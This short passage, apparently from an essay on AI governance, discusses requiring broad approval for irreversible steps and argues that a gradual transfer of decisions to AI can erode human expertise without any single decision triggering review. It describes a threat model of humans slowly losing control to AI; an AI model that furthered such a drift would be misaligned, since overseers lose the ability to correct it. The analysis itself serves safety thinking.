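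Designers could also require broad approval for any step that people cannot reverse, such as sending out probes to settle other star systems. They would have to recognise that a step is irreversible, but not know whether it is wise. Irreversibility is easier to recognise in a probe launch than in a slow transfer of decisions to AI. Any one office that replaces its staff with AI could hire them back the following year, but after enough offices have replaced their staff, there may be nobody left who knows the work, and no single decision would have needed approval.
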